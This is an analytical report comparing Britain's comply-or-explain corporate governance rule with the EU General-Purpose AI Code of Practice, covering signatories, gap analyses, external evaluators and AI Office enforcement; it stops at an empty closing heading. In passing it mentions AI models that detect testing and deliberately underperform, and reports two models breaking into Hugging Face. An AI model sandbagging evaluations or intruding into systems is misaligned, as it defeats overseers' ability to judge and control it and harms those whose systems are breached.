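# How well the comply-or-explain model fits the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

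## The two systems being compared

"Comply or explain" is a rule in corporate governance, which covers how companies are run and how their directors are held to account. It requires a company listed on a stock exchange to either follow a code of good practice or publish its reasons for not doing so. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the GPAI Code) looks similar, because AI companies may decline to follow it and the European Commission then expects them to explain what they do instead. How similar are the two, and can we learn anything about the second from three decades of experience with the first?

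### Comply or explain

The comply-or-explain rule comes from Britain. In 1991, after the company Polly Peck had gone insolvent following years of false accounts, a committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury began to look into financial reporting. When scandals followed at the bank BCCI and in Robert Maxwell's companies, the committee widened its work to corporate governance in general. The Cadbury Report, published in 1992, mainly recommended that different people serve as chief executive and chair, and that a board have at least three non-executive directors (directors with no management job in the company) and an audit committee of non-executives. These recommendations sound tame today but caused a good deal of controversy at the time, even though they did little more than describe existing best practice.

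The committee proposed a voluntary Code of Best Practice, backed by disclosure, rather than a statute (Board Agenda, 2018). It did so partly because an arrangement that suits a bank with thousands of shareholders may not suit a small firm whose founder still owns half the shares. The committee also worried that companies would follow the letter of legal minimum standards but ignore their spirit. In 1994 the principles became an appendix to the Listing Rules, the conditions a company must meet to have its shares listed in London. Companies did not have to follow the principles, but they had to tell the market why if they chose not to.

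After several rewrites, that text became the UK Corporate Governance Code (the UK Code), which a regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), maintains. The latest edition, from January 2024, applies to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2025, except for one provision on internal controls that started a year later. The UK Code has two layers, and the difference between them matters for the rest of this report.

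The upper layer consists of broad principles. Companies must apply them and report on how they did so. Under Principle F, for instance, the chair should show objective judgement throughout their time in the post. It is hard to think of a good reason for not applying that. The lower layer consists of provisions, which are much more specific. Under one of them, the chair of the committee on directors' pay should first have served on such a committee for at least twelve months. Only the provisions are "comply or explain" in the strict sense, because a company can either follow them or do something else and explain why.

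The UK Code gets its legal force from the Listing Rules. According to the Financial Reporting Council's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024), these rules require companies in two categories, commercial companies and closed-ended investment funds, to apply the Code's principles and to comply with its provisions or explain, wherever they are incorporated. A company may therefore depart from a provision, but it must disclose the departure. Its annual report must either state that it complied with every provision for the whole year or list the provisions it departed from and say where each departure is explained.

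The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) does not want a departure to be treated as an admission of fault. Its *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026) describes a reasoned explanation as a sign of better governance than box-ticking and urges shareholders not to favour strict compliance for its own sake. Not everyone seems to share this view, since the FRC also complains that some people have turned a flexible framework into a compliance exercise from which companies feel they cannot depart.

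Shareholders judge the explanation. If they find it weak, they can raise the matter with the board, vote against directors at the annual general meeting or, as a last resort, sell their shares. If enough of them sell, the share price falls, which penalises the company for its choice. The system is meant to let the market, rather than a court, decide whether a given standard suits a given company.

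Suppose a woman joined a company's board as a non-executive director in 2016 and became its chair in 2021. Under Provision 19, a chair should not normally stay more than nine years after first joining the board, so she reaches the limit in 2025, after only four years as chair. She does not have to resign. The provision allows an extension "for a limited time", particularly for someone who was already a non-executive director when she became chair, and the board can also choose to keep her beyond that. In either case, the board must explain its decision to shareholders.

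The board therefore writes one into the annual report. It names Provision 19 and sets out the background, for example that the chief executive is about to retire and the board does not want to lose both of its leading figures in the same year. The FRC would like to see clear reasons and the criteria the board used to evaluate the decision. The board should also address the risk that someone who has served on it for a decade may find it harder to challenge the managers she has worked with. It might say that another director will lead a yearly review of her performance. Finally, it should say when a successor will take over, for example by the 2027 annual general meeting.

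A careful board will have talked to its largest shareholders before publishing its explanation. The chair then stands for re-election at the shareholder meeting. Shareholders vote on her rather than on the explanation, although a bad explanation can lose her votes. If they re-elect her, the matter is closed until the next report. If they are unhappy, they can remove her or re-elect her with an embarrassing number of votes against, but there is no fine for the tenth year itself.

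The model has spread from Britain to Germany, the Netherlands and a number of other countries, which use it for their own corporate governance codes. In Sweden, a company that departs from a rule must explain why and describe what it does instead, which is close to what the European Commission now wants from AI companies.

### The GPAI Code

The GPAI Code, by contrast, has a statute behind it. The AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and part of it deals with general-purpose AI models. Chambers' *Introduction*, a legal guide to the GPAI Code, summarises the definition as a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many other systems. The models behind ChatGPT and Gemini are examples. The duties fall on the provider, which Deloitte broadly describes as whoever develops a model, or commissions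 its development, and places it on the EU market.

Article 53 of the Act requires all providers, with some exceptions for open-source models, to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training. Under Article 55, providers of systemic-risk models, which are the most capable ones, must also test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists harmful manipulation and loss of human control among the kinds of risk the Commission has in mind.

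A model counts as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and have a significant impact on the EU market. Since that is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations by a computer). This threshold is a crude measure. Soder and Prović (2025) report in *From Code to Compliance* that the drafters of the GPAI Code expected its strictest part to cover between 5 and 15 providers at any time, while the threshold would already have caught about 33 models in July 2025. One provider can have several models, so the gap is smaller than it looks, but the group is still somewhat larger than the drafters intended.

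Both articles are general on purpose. Detailed rules about AI go out of date quickly, and vague ones leave companies guessing what they have to do. The EU's usual answer is to have its standards bodies work out the technical detail, but that can take years, and the duties were due to start in August 2025. Soder and Prović present the GPAI Code as a bridge across this gap, more or less a manual for complying with the Act and a good indication of how the Commission will read it. (Prović is an official at the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers, so this is partly an insider's account.)

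Work on the Code began in July 2024. The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting, and more than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, civil society, rightsholders and national governments took part. According to the European Commission, the experts went through three rounds of consultation, over 1,600 written submissions and the feedback from 40 workshops. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, two months late. Deloitte attributes the delay to substantive disagreements among the participants.

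According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, the GPAI Code contains twelve commitments. They fall into three chapters. The transparency chapter is mostly about paperwork and includes a form on which a provider records the facts about its model that the AI Act requires. The copyright chapter contains five measures, including one on how a provider's software collects material from the web. A provider that follows this chapter can show that it meets the AI Act's copyright duty, but the courts still decide whether it has obeyed copyright law itself.

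The safety and security chapter is for providers of systemic-risk models and goes much further than the other two. A signatory (a provider that has signed the GPAI Code or one of its chapters) must write a framework that sets out how it will find and manage serious risks, with thresholds fixed in advance. It then tests its models at set points during development and compares the results with those thresholds. Depending on the outcome, it releases the model, adds safeguards or stops. The signatory sends the AI Office a report on each model when it goes on the market or shortly afterwards. The chapter also covers how the signatory is organised, including who is responsible for overseeing risk and whether the safety teams have enough resources.

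On 1 August 2025 the Commission issued its opinion that the GPAI Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, as CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports. The AI Board, in which the member states sit, also confirmed that the GPAI Code is adequate. Signatories can therefore show that they comply with the Act by adhering to the GPAI Code, while other providers have to show it by what the Act calls alternative adequate means. On the Commission's account, signing adds no new duties, since the GPAI Code only gives guidance on duties that providers already have.

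Those duties began on 2 August 2025. For the first year the Commission could not fine anyone for breaching them, and it promised to treat signatories still catching up as acting in good faith. Its enforcement powers started on 2 August 2026. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) called Brussels the world's top AI regulator that day. Three weeks later the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, which Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate part of the Act, to December 2027 and later.

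In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies as signatories. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI. The others are Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, Writer, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Almawave, Fastweb, Domyn, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta.

Elon Musk's company xAI is listed separately because it signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign. The list has shrunk slightly since August 2025, when the European Commission (2025) also named Re-AuditIA and Virtuo Turing. Both had been removed by the following September. The Commission gives no reason on the page, though signatories may withdraw at any time. The figure of more than 180 signatories reported in the press in the summer of 2026 refers to a different code, on labelling AI-generated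 content.

### Where the comparison comes from

The likeness between the two systems rests largely on the word "explain". The European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing says that providers that do not adhere to the GPAI Code must report their measures to the AI Office and are "expected to explain how the measures they implement ensure compliance". The Commission suggests they could do this with a gap analysis, which compares the provider's own measures with those in the GPAI Code. As with the UK Code, most of the big companies follow a voluntary text, and a company that departs from it has to explain its approach in writing, measured against that text.

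Commentators on the GPAI Code have tended to compare it with things other than comply or explain. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* treats it as a form of "choice architecture", an arrangement of incentives that nudges companies towards compliance. *The AI Act’s GPAI Code*, a legal commentary on the draft from early 2025, finds perhaps the closest precedent in the codes of conduct under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. No particular author seems to have proposed the analogy with comply or explain, which comes from comparing the legal texts and the official guidance.

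The GDPR codes are probably legally closer to the Code of Practice, since they too help companies show that they are obeying binding rules. But the GDPR has applied only since 2018, while British companies have been writing down their reasons for not following a code since the 1990s.

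## What it means to depart and to explain

A company that departs from a provision of the UK Code and explains why has met the Listing Rules' requirements on that point. An AI provider's duties, however, come from the AI Act and apply whether or not it signs the GPAI Code. If it does not follow the Code, its explanation has to show that it fulfils those duties another way.

The two systems also make different things optional. A company listed in London has to report against the UK Code every year, whereas a provider can ignore the GPAI Code indefinitely but must still comply with the EU AI Act.

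The difference is a little smaller than this suggests. A company that departs from a provision must still apply the UK Code's principles, and the Financial Reporting Council expects its alternative to stay "within the spirit of the Code". One could therefore compare the AI Act's duties to the principles and the GPAI Code's measures to the provisions. But the British principles are so broad that almost any sensible arrangement satisfies them, whereas an AI provider that departs from a measure has to prove that its alternative fulfils the Act's duties.

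### Alternative adequate means

The phrase "alternative adequate means" appears in Article 53(4) of the AI Act, which covers the duties of all providers, and in Article 55(2), which covers the extra duties for systemic-risk models. Under both articles, a provider may rely on a code of practice, at least until there is a harmonised standard (a technical standard that the EU's standards bodies write at the Commission's request). Once that standard exists, the provider may follow it instead. A provider that does neither "shall demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission" (Article 55(2), quoted in an overview of AI safety laws by METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities).

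The Act leaves open what counts as adequate. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the gap analysis as one example of a suitable explanation, but they do not require this form or provide a template.

A gap analysis compares a provider's practices with the GPAI Code, but the provider's legal duty is to comply with the AI Act, and the two may differ in what they require. If one of the Code's measures goes further than the Act, a provider could drop it without replacing it, provided it can show that the Act does not require it. This is difficult to show because Articles 53 and 55 are very general, and the Code is the most detailed account of them that the Commission has endorsed. A provider that relies on the Act's text alone has little to support its case.

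In one case, an explanation can replace action. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers need not retrain models that were on the market before August 2025, or make them unlearn material, if this is impossible, if information about the training data is missing, or if retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden. They must disclose and justify such cases in their copyright policy and summary of training content. This is almost comply or explain in the British sense, but it covers only past conduct that a provider cannot easily undo.

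Article 56 governs codes of practice and calls for a published assessment of whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The original wording of the EU AI Act (2024) also allowed the Commission to approve a code by a formal act and give it "a general validity within the Union". The effect of such approval was never entirely clear, but it might have ruled out alternative adequate means by making the code the only accepted way to show compliance. Another version of *Article 56* lacks this provision, so the Commission may no longer have this power.

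### What a signature is worth

According to the Commission's guidelines, a harmonised standard carries a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the authorities must assume those who follow it obey the law unless there is evidence to the contrary, but a code of practice does not. Some commentary wrongly credits signatories with this presumption. The GPAI Code's own objectives, which appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, also state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The law firm William Fry's *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* overstates the effect of signing more mildly, describing it as "strong proof of compliance". The Commission only calls adherence a straightforward way of demonstrating compliance.

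A signatory gets a simpler relationship with the AI Office. The Commission concentrates on whether the signatory follows the GPAI Code, promises it "increased trust" and may count its commitments in its favour when setting a fine. According to the Commission, a signatory can decide whether to sign the new version when the text changes. If it withdraws altogether, it loses these benefits but keeps all its legal duties.

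### Refusing, signing in part and departing after signing

Meta refused to sign any part of the GPAI Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, announced the decision in July 2025, saying that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. METR gives Meta as its example of a company that must now show compliance through alternative adequate means. If the Code does go far beyond the Act, Meta's task should be easier, since the company only has to comply with the Act.

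The European Commission explains that a provider that leaves out a chapter loses the benefit of signing for the duties in that chapter, so xAI has to show by alternative adequate means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. The Act foresees only the opposite choice, in Article 56, which lets providers without systemic-risk models limit themselves to the duties in Article 53 and so sign only the transparency and copyright chapters. But the Commission has accepted xAI's choice, and it is hard to see who would challenge it.

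A provider may also sign the GPAI Code and then want to depart from a single measure, as British companies routinely do under comply-or-explain. The Code has no general clause that allows this in exchange for an explanation, but its safety and security chapter, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, allows it in several specific cases.

The clearest example of a permitted departure concerns security. An appendix to the GPAI Code lists objectives and methods for meeting them. For example, the method for reducing the risk from malware and portable devices is a policy on removable media such as USB sticks. A signatory may use a different method, perhaps because its computer systems are unusual, if the alternative achieves the same objective. It must then justify the change in its Model Report, the document it sends the AI Office about each model. This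 is probably the closest the GPAI Code comes to comply or explain, with the objective corresponding to a principle in the British corporate governance code and the method to a provision.

Signatories have more freedom in how they organise themselves. They must divide responsibility for systemic risk in a way that suits their structure. They are presumed to have done so if they follow a model arrangement in the chapter, which includes a board committee for oversight and a senior manager for risk who does not also run research or product development. They can choose another arrangement, but the presumption will not apply.

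If a signatory relies on a particular best practice or a more innovative method, it must record its reasons and show them to the AI Office on request. One of the chapter's recitals welcomes alternatives that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently, and suggests that other providers might adopt them. The FRC similarly praises well-explained departures, but under the EU Code the provider has to demonstrate the results.

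The rule on external evaluators is much stricter. Signatories must have independent outsiders, as well as their own staff, test a systemic-risk model, and the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter lists only two exceptions. One is for a model at least as safe as an earlier model that the signatory knows well. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from trivial differences. The other applies if the signatory searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. The signatory must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. In both cases, it must justify the lack of external evaluation in its Model Report.

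A signatory that skips a measure that does not allow departures breaks its commitment. The GPAI Code does not specify the consequences, but presumably the provider then has to prove compliance on that point as a non-signatory would.

### What a good explanation contains

The Financial Reporting Council lists five criteria for a good explanation. It should set out the context, give a convincing rationale for the company's alternative approach, consider the risks and how the company mitigates them, state whether and when the company intends to comply, and be understandable and persuasive. Companies can decide how much of each to include.

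The FRC's model example of an explanation comes from Rolls-Royce. In January 2020 Irene Dorner became chair of its committee on directors' pay after five months as a member, although the UK Code's minimum is twelve. The company acknowledged the requirement, gave the dates and explained why it trusted her with the job. She had attended six of the committee's meetings since joining the board, and had once run human resources for 55,000 unionised workers at HSBC. By contrast, the FRC criticises a company that justified keeping a chair who was not independent by saying that the chair "continues to lead the Board effectively", which gives shareholders very little to act on.

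The Commission's guidelines contain no such checklist for a gap analysis, but one can infer most of it from the AI Act and the guidelines:

| FRC criterion | Explanation under the UK Code | Gap analysis under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Why the provision does not suit the company | Which of the GPAI Code's measures the provider does not use, and for which models |
| Rationale | Why the alternative works better for this company | How the alternative fulfils the legal duty |
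| Risks and mitigation | What could go wrong with the alternative, and the board's response | What the alternative could miss, and the provider's response |
| Timescale | When the company will comply, or that it has no plans to | How the provider complies with the Act now |
| Clarity | Plain and persuasive enough for investors | Detailed enough for the AI Office to check |

Context, rationale and risks carry over fairly well, although a provider has to prove more in its rationale. The timescale changes completely. The FRC accepts indefinite departures, though it finds it helpful if a company says that its departure is indefinite and what might make it reconsider. A provider may also decline indefinitely to follow the GPAI Code, but it may not postpone compliance with the AI Act. If it promised to comply fully within two years, it would be admitting that it is breaking the law today, unless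 its model is old enough to have until August 2027 to comply.

### An internal team instead of external evaluators

A provider might want its own staff to do all the testing of a new systemic-risk model because it employs good specialists and fears that outsiders would leak details before the launch.

Under a British-style rule, the company would name the measure on external evaluation, explain its worry about leaks and describe its internal team's qualifications. It would admit that employees may hesitate to report bad results shortly before a launch, and say that the team answers to the board rather than to the head of product. It could also say that it has no plans ever to use outside evaluators. Investors might not like this explanation, but the company would have followed the rule.

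A provider that has not signed the GPAI Code could start its gap analysis from the same text. The fear of leaks would count for little in that analysis, because it explains the provider's choice but doesn't show whether the testing is good enough. The provider would also have to consider what external evaluators contribute, part of which is skill that an internal team can match. For evaluators on a provider's own staff, the Future of Life Institute's text of the chapter suggests qualifications such as a PhD or three years of relevant work, and it treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

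The other part is independence, which the chapter defines as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider. Employees cannot meet that definition. The provider could offer a partial substitute, such as letting outsiders repeat a sample of the tests, or it could argue that the AI Act does not require independence.

That argument might succeed. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models but does not mention external evaluators. While the GPAI Code was still a draft, industry lobbyists argued that the Act allows either internal or external testing. It is unclear whether the AI Office would agree.

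If the provider had signed the safety and security chapter, it could not use this argument to avoid the measure, because a preference for its own staff is not one of the two exceptions. It would have to hire outsiders or withdraw, so on this point a signatory has less freedom than a provider that did not sign.

### Is the GPAI Code really voluntary?

The law firm William Fry sees the GPAI Code as close to a baseline for proving compliance, and it warned of a two-tier system in which signatories would have a year of protection while other providers faced immediate legal risk. The warning was somewhat overstated, since the Commission could not fine anyone during that year, which is now over. But according to the European Commission, providers that have not signed the Code may still receive more requests than signatories for information and for access to their models, and these requests can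 continue for as long as a model is in use.

The Commission says it knows less about providers that have not signed the Code. Signatories have already told the AI Office how they intend to comply, while non-signatories will typically need to supply more detail, including about later changes to their models. This is a fair reason to ask non-signatories more questions, but it implies that a provider with a thorough gap analysis should face few extra ones. If the AI Office kept questioning such a provider anyway, the requests would start to look like a penalty for not signing.

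Mätzler's reading of the first requests for information gives some support to the firm's point about a baseline. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, concludes that the AI Office expects providers to have signed the GPAI Code or to be complying with "its three chapters another way". Strictly speaking, providers that haven't signed only have to comply with the Act, not the Code's chapters. Mätzler's wording may just be loose. But if the AI Office shares this view, a provider that meets the Act without matching the Code could have difficulty, even though signing is voluntary.

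## Who judges the explanation

*Comply or explain in corporate governance codes* (Keay, 2014) describes how, in Britain, the market judges whether a company's explanation is good enough. This falls above all to the company's own shareholders, who are supposed to act if they aren't satisfied. No British regulator makes that decision, whereas in the EU the AI Office assesses the explanation on behalf of the Commission, which can impose penalties.

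Leaving the judgement to shareholders makes sense if they understand the explanation, lose money if it is bad, can punish the company for it, and have enough similar companies to compare it with. The AI Office is in a different position on all four conditions.

### Understanding the explanation

A shareholder can usually follow a board's reasons for keeping its chair for a tenth year, because the facts are simple and mostly in the annual report. An AI provider's explanation may depend on whether its tests would have revealed that a model can help someone build a biological weapon. Few people can judge that, and most of those who can will never see the explanation.

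Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, reserve most of the documents for the AI Office:

| Document | Reader | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Framework (how the provider manages serious risks in general) | AI Office | Unredacted, within five business days of its approval |
| Model Report (why the risks of one model are acceptable) | AI Office | By the model's release, or up to 15 business days later if the provider sends an interim report; redactions only where national security law requires them |
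| Detailed descriptions of the model's design, tests and safeguards | AI Office | On request; the provider keeps them for at least ten years after release |
| Summaries of the Framework and Model Report | The public | Only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and without sensitive details |

Explanations from providers that have not signed also go to the European Commission's AI Office.

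There are good reasons for this secrecy. A detailed description of a safeguard may help someone bypass it, and companies don't want to reveal their methods to rivals. *Article 78* (as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and source code. But CSET (2025), a think tank at Georgetown University, regrets that the limited disclosure leaves the public with much less to scrutinise.

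Oxford Law Blogs (2025) adds that trade-secret claims can make the Act harder to enforce. This is probably a bigger problem for outsiders than for the AI Office, since signatories must give the Office their reports largely unredacted. In formal proceedings, the Commission can also make a company justify each confidentiality claim, and may disregard any it doesn't justify.

The provider knows things about its testing that no one else does. It chooses most of the tests, decides how hard to push the model in each, and knows what it tried and abandoned. A Model Report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. Random sampling makes it harder for the provider to pick flattering examples, but the samples are still weak evidence if the test was weak.

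In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a policy brief for the European Policy Centre, Torchio and Goodger (2025) criticise the Code for requiring full reports only when a model is released, by which time it may be too late to deal with a new danger. They would like providers to share interim reports earlier.

The AI Office also relies on providers to report incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the break-in from a company blog post. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after discovering that their model was involved, so even a company that reports on time may tell the regulator several days after it finds out.

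A small shareholder knows even less than the AI Office. Someone who owns a few hundred shares can do little more than read the annual report and ask a question at the annual meeting. The AI Office can demand internal documents and test the model, so it is clearly the better judge in terms of access to information.

Access only helps people who know what to look for, though. Soder and Prović argue that the AI Office needs a "deep bench of talent" to scrutinise such complex systems. Its evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Even the provider may not fully understand its model. For example, a model might detect that it is being tested and deliberately do badly, which the Code includes in its definition of deception. Corporate governance has no equivalent problem, since a board knows basic facts such as how long its chair has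 served.

### Who pays for a bad explanation

If a chair who has stayed too long fails to stop a ruinous takeover, the share price falls. Employees and lenders may also suffer, but the shareholders who accepted the company's explanation for keeping the chair bear much of the loss, so they have a reason to read it carefully.

Harm from a frontier model falls largely on people outside the company that provides it. If criminals use one to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients suffer first, and the company's shareholders lose only what courts, regulators and customers make the company pay. The shareholders can't lose more than they invested, however large the damage.

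Suppose an extra round of testing costs a provider €100 million and lowers the chance of a €50 billion disaster by one percentage point. The testing is worth €500 million to society, five times its cost. But if the company would have to pay for only a tenth of the damage, the testing is worth just €50 million to shareholders, and they would do better without it. (These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever the company expects to pay for only a small part of the harm.)

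The GPAI Code leaves a lot of room for this conflict of interest because providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. As CSET points out, they must at least set their limits in advance, which makes it harder to relax them just before a launch.

Investors are one possible audience for an AI provider's explanation. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are all listed companies, and their investors have good reason to care whether a model could lead to a fine, a lawsuit or a ban in Europe. In principle, Meta's shareholders could demand to know why the company refuses to sign the GPAI Code and vote against directors if they dislike the answer.

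Providers write these explanations for the AI Office, not for investors, and a shareholder may see a summary of the Model Report at best. Even with the full text, investors would mainly want to know what a risk could cost the company. Some large funds might take a broader view because they own shares in almost everything, including businesses that a bad model could hurt. But their interest is still much narrower than the public's, since much of what a disaster would destroy is not in anyone's portfolio.

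Officials at the AI Office don't personally lose money either if they accept a poor explanation. But the same is true to some extent of a fund manager who votes with other people's savings, and the AI Office at least acts for the people who would be harmed. Fines can also shift some of the cost of poor testing back to shareholders, and the Commission can impose them without waiting for a disaster.

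### Punishing a bad explanation

British shareholders can vote against directors or sell their shares, but both options have limits. Keay notes that investment policies or contracts may stop big investors from selling, and that selling a large block of shares can mean a substantial loss. Small investors can sell easily, but their votes have little effect unless others join them, and they may not find it worthwhile to monitor the company.

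The Commission has much stronger tools. A provider that has not signed the GPAI Code might want only its own staff to test a new systemic-risk model. In its explanation to the AI Office, it might praise the team's experience but barely describe the tests.

The AI Office can begin with an informal discussion, which the Act calls a structured dialogue. Under Article 91, the European Commission can then formally request the provider's test records and anything else it needs to assess compliance. In the request, the Commission has to state its purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

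If the records aren't enough to settle the matter, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board. *Article 92* allows the European Commission to appoint independent experts for this, so outside evaluators may still assess the model.

Evaluators can get much deeper access than a shareholder could expect. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), this access may include the model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it behaves), the computers that run the model, and everything the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do.

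If the evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can request safeguards. *Article 93* (European Commission) also lets it ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider offers to fix the problem during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make the offer binding and take no further action. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies often promise to change their behaviour to end an investigation.

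Article 93 mentions measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 but oddly omits Article 55, which contains the special duties for systemic-risk models. To demand better safeguards under Article 93, the Commission apparently needs an evaluation that reveals a serious risk. Poor paperwork alone would not be enough, although it could still lead to a fine.

The European Commission's text of *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million cap therefore applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph estimates that Alphabet's maximum fine would be more than €9 billion. Christoph also says the cap is only 1% for companies that withhold information or refuse access to a model, but the Commission's text applies the 3% cap to these cases too.

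Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages, plus annexes. The Commission normally has five years from the offence to act, and an information request restarts that period. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if there is initial evidence of a breach.

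Signing the GPAI Code can affect the size of a fine. Article 101 requires the Commission to take account of a provider's commitments under a code of practice, but does not require it to reduce the fine because of them. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* raises the possibility of extra penalties for signatories that break their commitments. The Commission's guidelines make a reduction more likely, but probably not for a company that signed the Code and then ignored it.

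Shareholders have one advantage over the Commission, because they can vote against a director simply for giving an unconvincing explanation. The Commission can fine a provider only if the provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act or failed to cooperate. A vague explanation is not necessarily an offence, but the Act requires providers outside the Code to demonstrate that their alternative means of compliance are adequate. The Commission could therefore argue that an explanation too vague to demonstrate this is itself a breach.

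The Commission may hesitate to use such heavy penalties, because withdrawing a popular model would also hurt the European businesses that had built products on it. The smaller steps therefore matter. Repeated requests for information take up a company's time and add to its legal fees, and a binding promise can fix a problem without taking the model off the market.

### Too few companies to compare

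Hundreds of companies report against the UK Code, and many have difficulty with the same provisions. An investor who doubts a board's reasons for keeping its chair past the nine-year limit can look at how other boards dealt with that limit. Over time, people learn from these comparisons what a decent explanation looks like.

This can hardly happen with frontier AI. The European Commission describes the safety chapter as relevant only to a "small number of providers", and very few have openly departed from the Code. Meta rejected all of it and xAI rejected two of its chapters. The two cases also differ, since Meta has to explain its approach to safety while xAI has to explain its approach to transparency and copyright.

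A single decision could therefore set the standard for all providers. If the AI Office accepted Meta's explanation even though Meta had not used external evaluators, other providers would soon ask why they were paying for them. If it rejected the explanation, other providers might decide that signing the code was the only safe option. Because the documents are confidential, they might learn the result but not the reasons.

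The Code's definitions make the small number of providers a bigger problem. "Best practice" means what is "accepted amongst providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" (Samwald et al.). If all of these companies neglected the same danger, neglecting it might count as best practice. The drafters seem to have anticipated this, since they require a provider's overall Framework to be "state of the art", which they define as going beyond best practice. But much of the relevant research takes place inside the same companies.

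On the other hand, the AI Office can read every systemic-risk provider's files and compare them in detail, including documents that the providers would never show each other. The FRC examines only a sample of 100 companies in its reviews of British reporting. The AI Office may well notice that one company skips a test that four others consider essential, and a few complete files may be more useful for finding such gaps than hundreds of short public explanations.

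The AI Office can also share what it learns without publishing anyone's secrets. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how signatories should divide responsibility for risk. It draws on best practice in other safety-critical industries and includes a detailed checklist. This is a sensible way to make up for a lack of peers, and a similar checklist for companies that reject the Code would be useful.

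### Capture and political pressure

When a few companies deal with one regulator for years, the regulator may start to see things their way, which economists call regulatory capture. A small group of firms can easily coordinate its lobbying, and the AI Office depends on the same firms for information and perhaps for staff. Soder and Prović recommend that the AI Office learn from Britain's AI Safety Institute, which hired experts directly from major tech companies. Hiring this way would help with the AI Office's lack of expertise, but some of the new officials would be judging their former colleagues.

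Some evidence suggests that industry influenced the GPAI Code. Torchio and Goodger cite a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. The report found that industry had privileged access to meetings and special workshops. Experts in the working groups complained that the Commission became less open in the final months. The last draft also dropped protections for whistleblowers.

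This evidence covers only the drafting, not the AI Office's later judgement of individual companies. The final text did keep external evaluation, which industry had opposed, and Torchio and Goodger consider it an acceptable compromise. It is plausible that a small number of companies makes capture more likely, but this remains conjecture in the AI Office's case.

Most of the leading providers are American, and Torchio and Goodger report that US government representatives tried to influence the discussions about the Code. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which also negotiates the EU's trade agreements, so a concession on AI could become part of a wider deal. By contrast, independent national authorities enforce the GDPR. Soder and Prović find some reassurance in reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, ruled out bargaining over the EU's digital rules in trade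 talks with the US.

The Commission's record with the Digital Services Act is mildly encouraging. Christoph recalls that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of gaining powers over large online platforms in 2023, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year, but the Commission was willing to take on powerful companies. A central regulator also avoids the uneven enforcement seen under the GDPR, where some national authorities have been slow or short of staff.

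Companies that build products on a general-purpose model can complain about its provider through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), and Gao describes further channels for the public and for whistleblowers. But most complainants cannot read the provider's explanation, so they have to guess what is wrong with it. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, which protects companies from an unfair regulator but offers less protection against a lenient one, because a company that was treated leniently has no reason to appeal.

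## Whether the lessons about stock explanations and weak monitoring carry over

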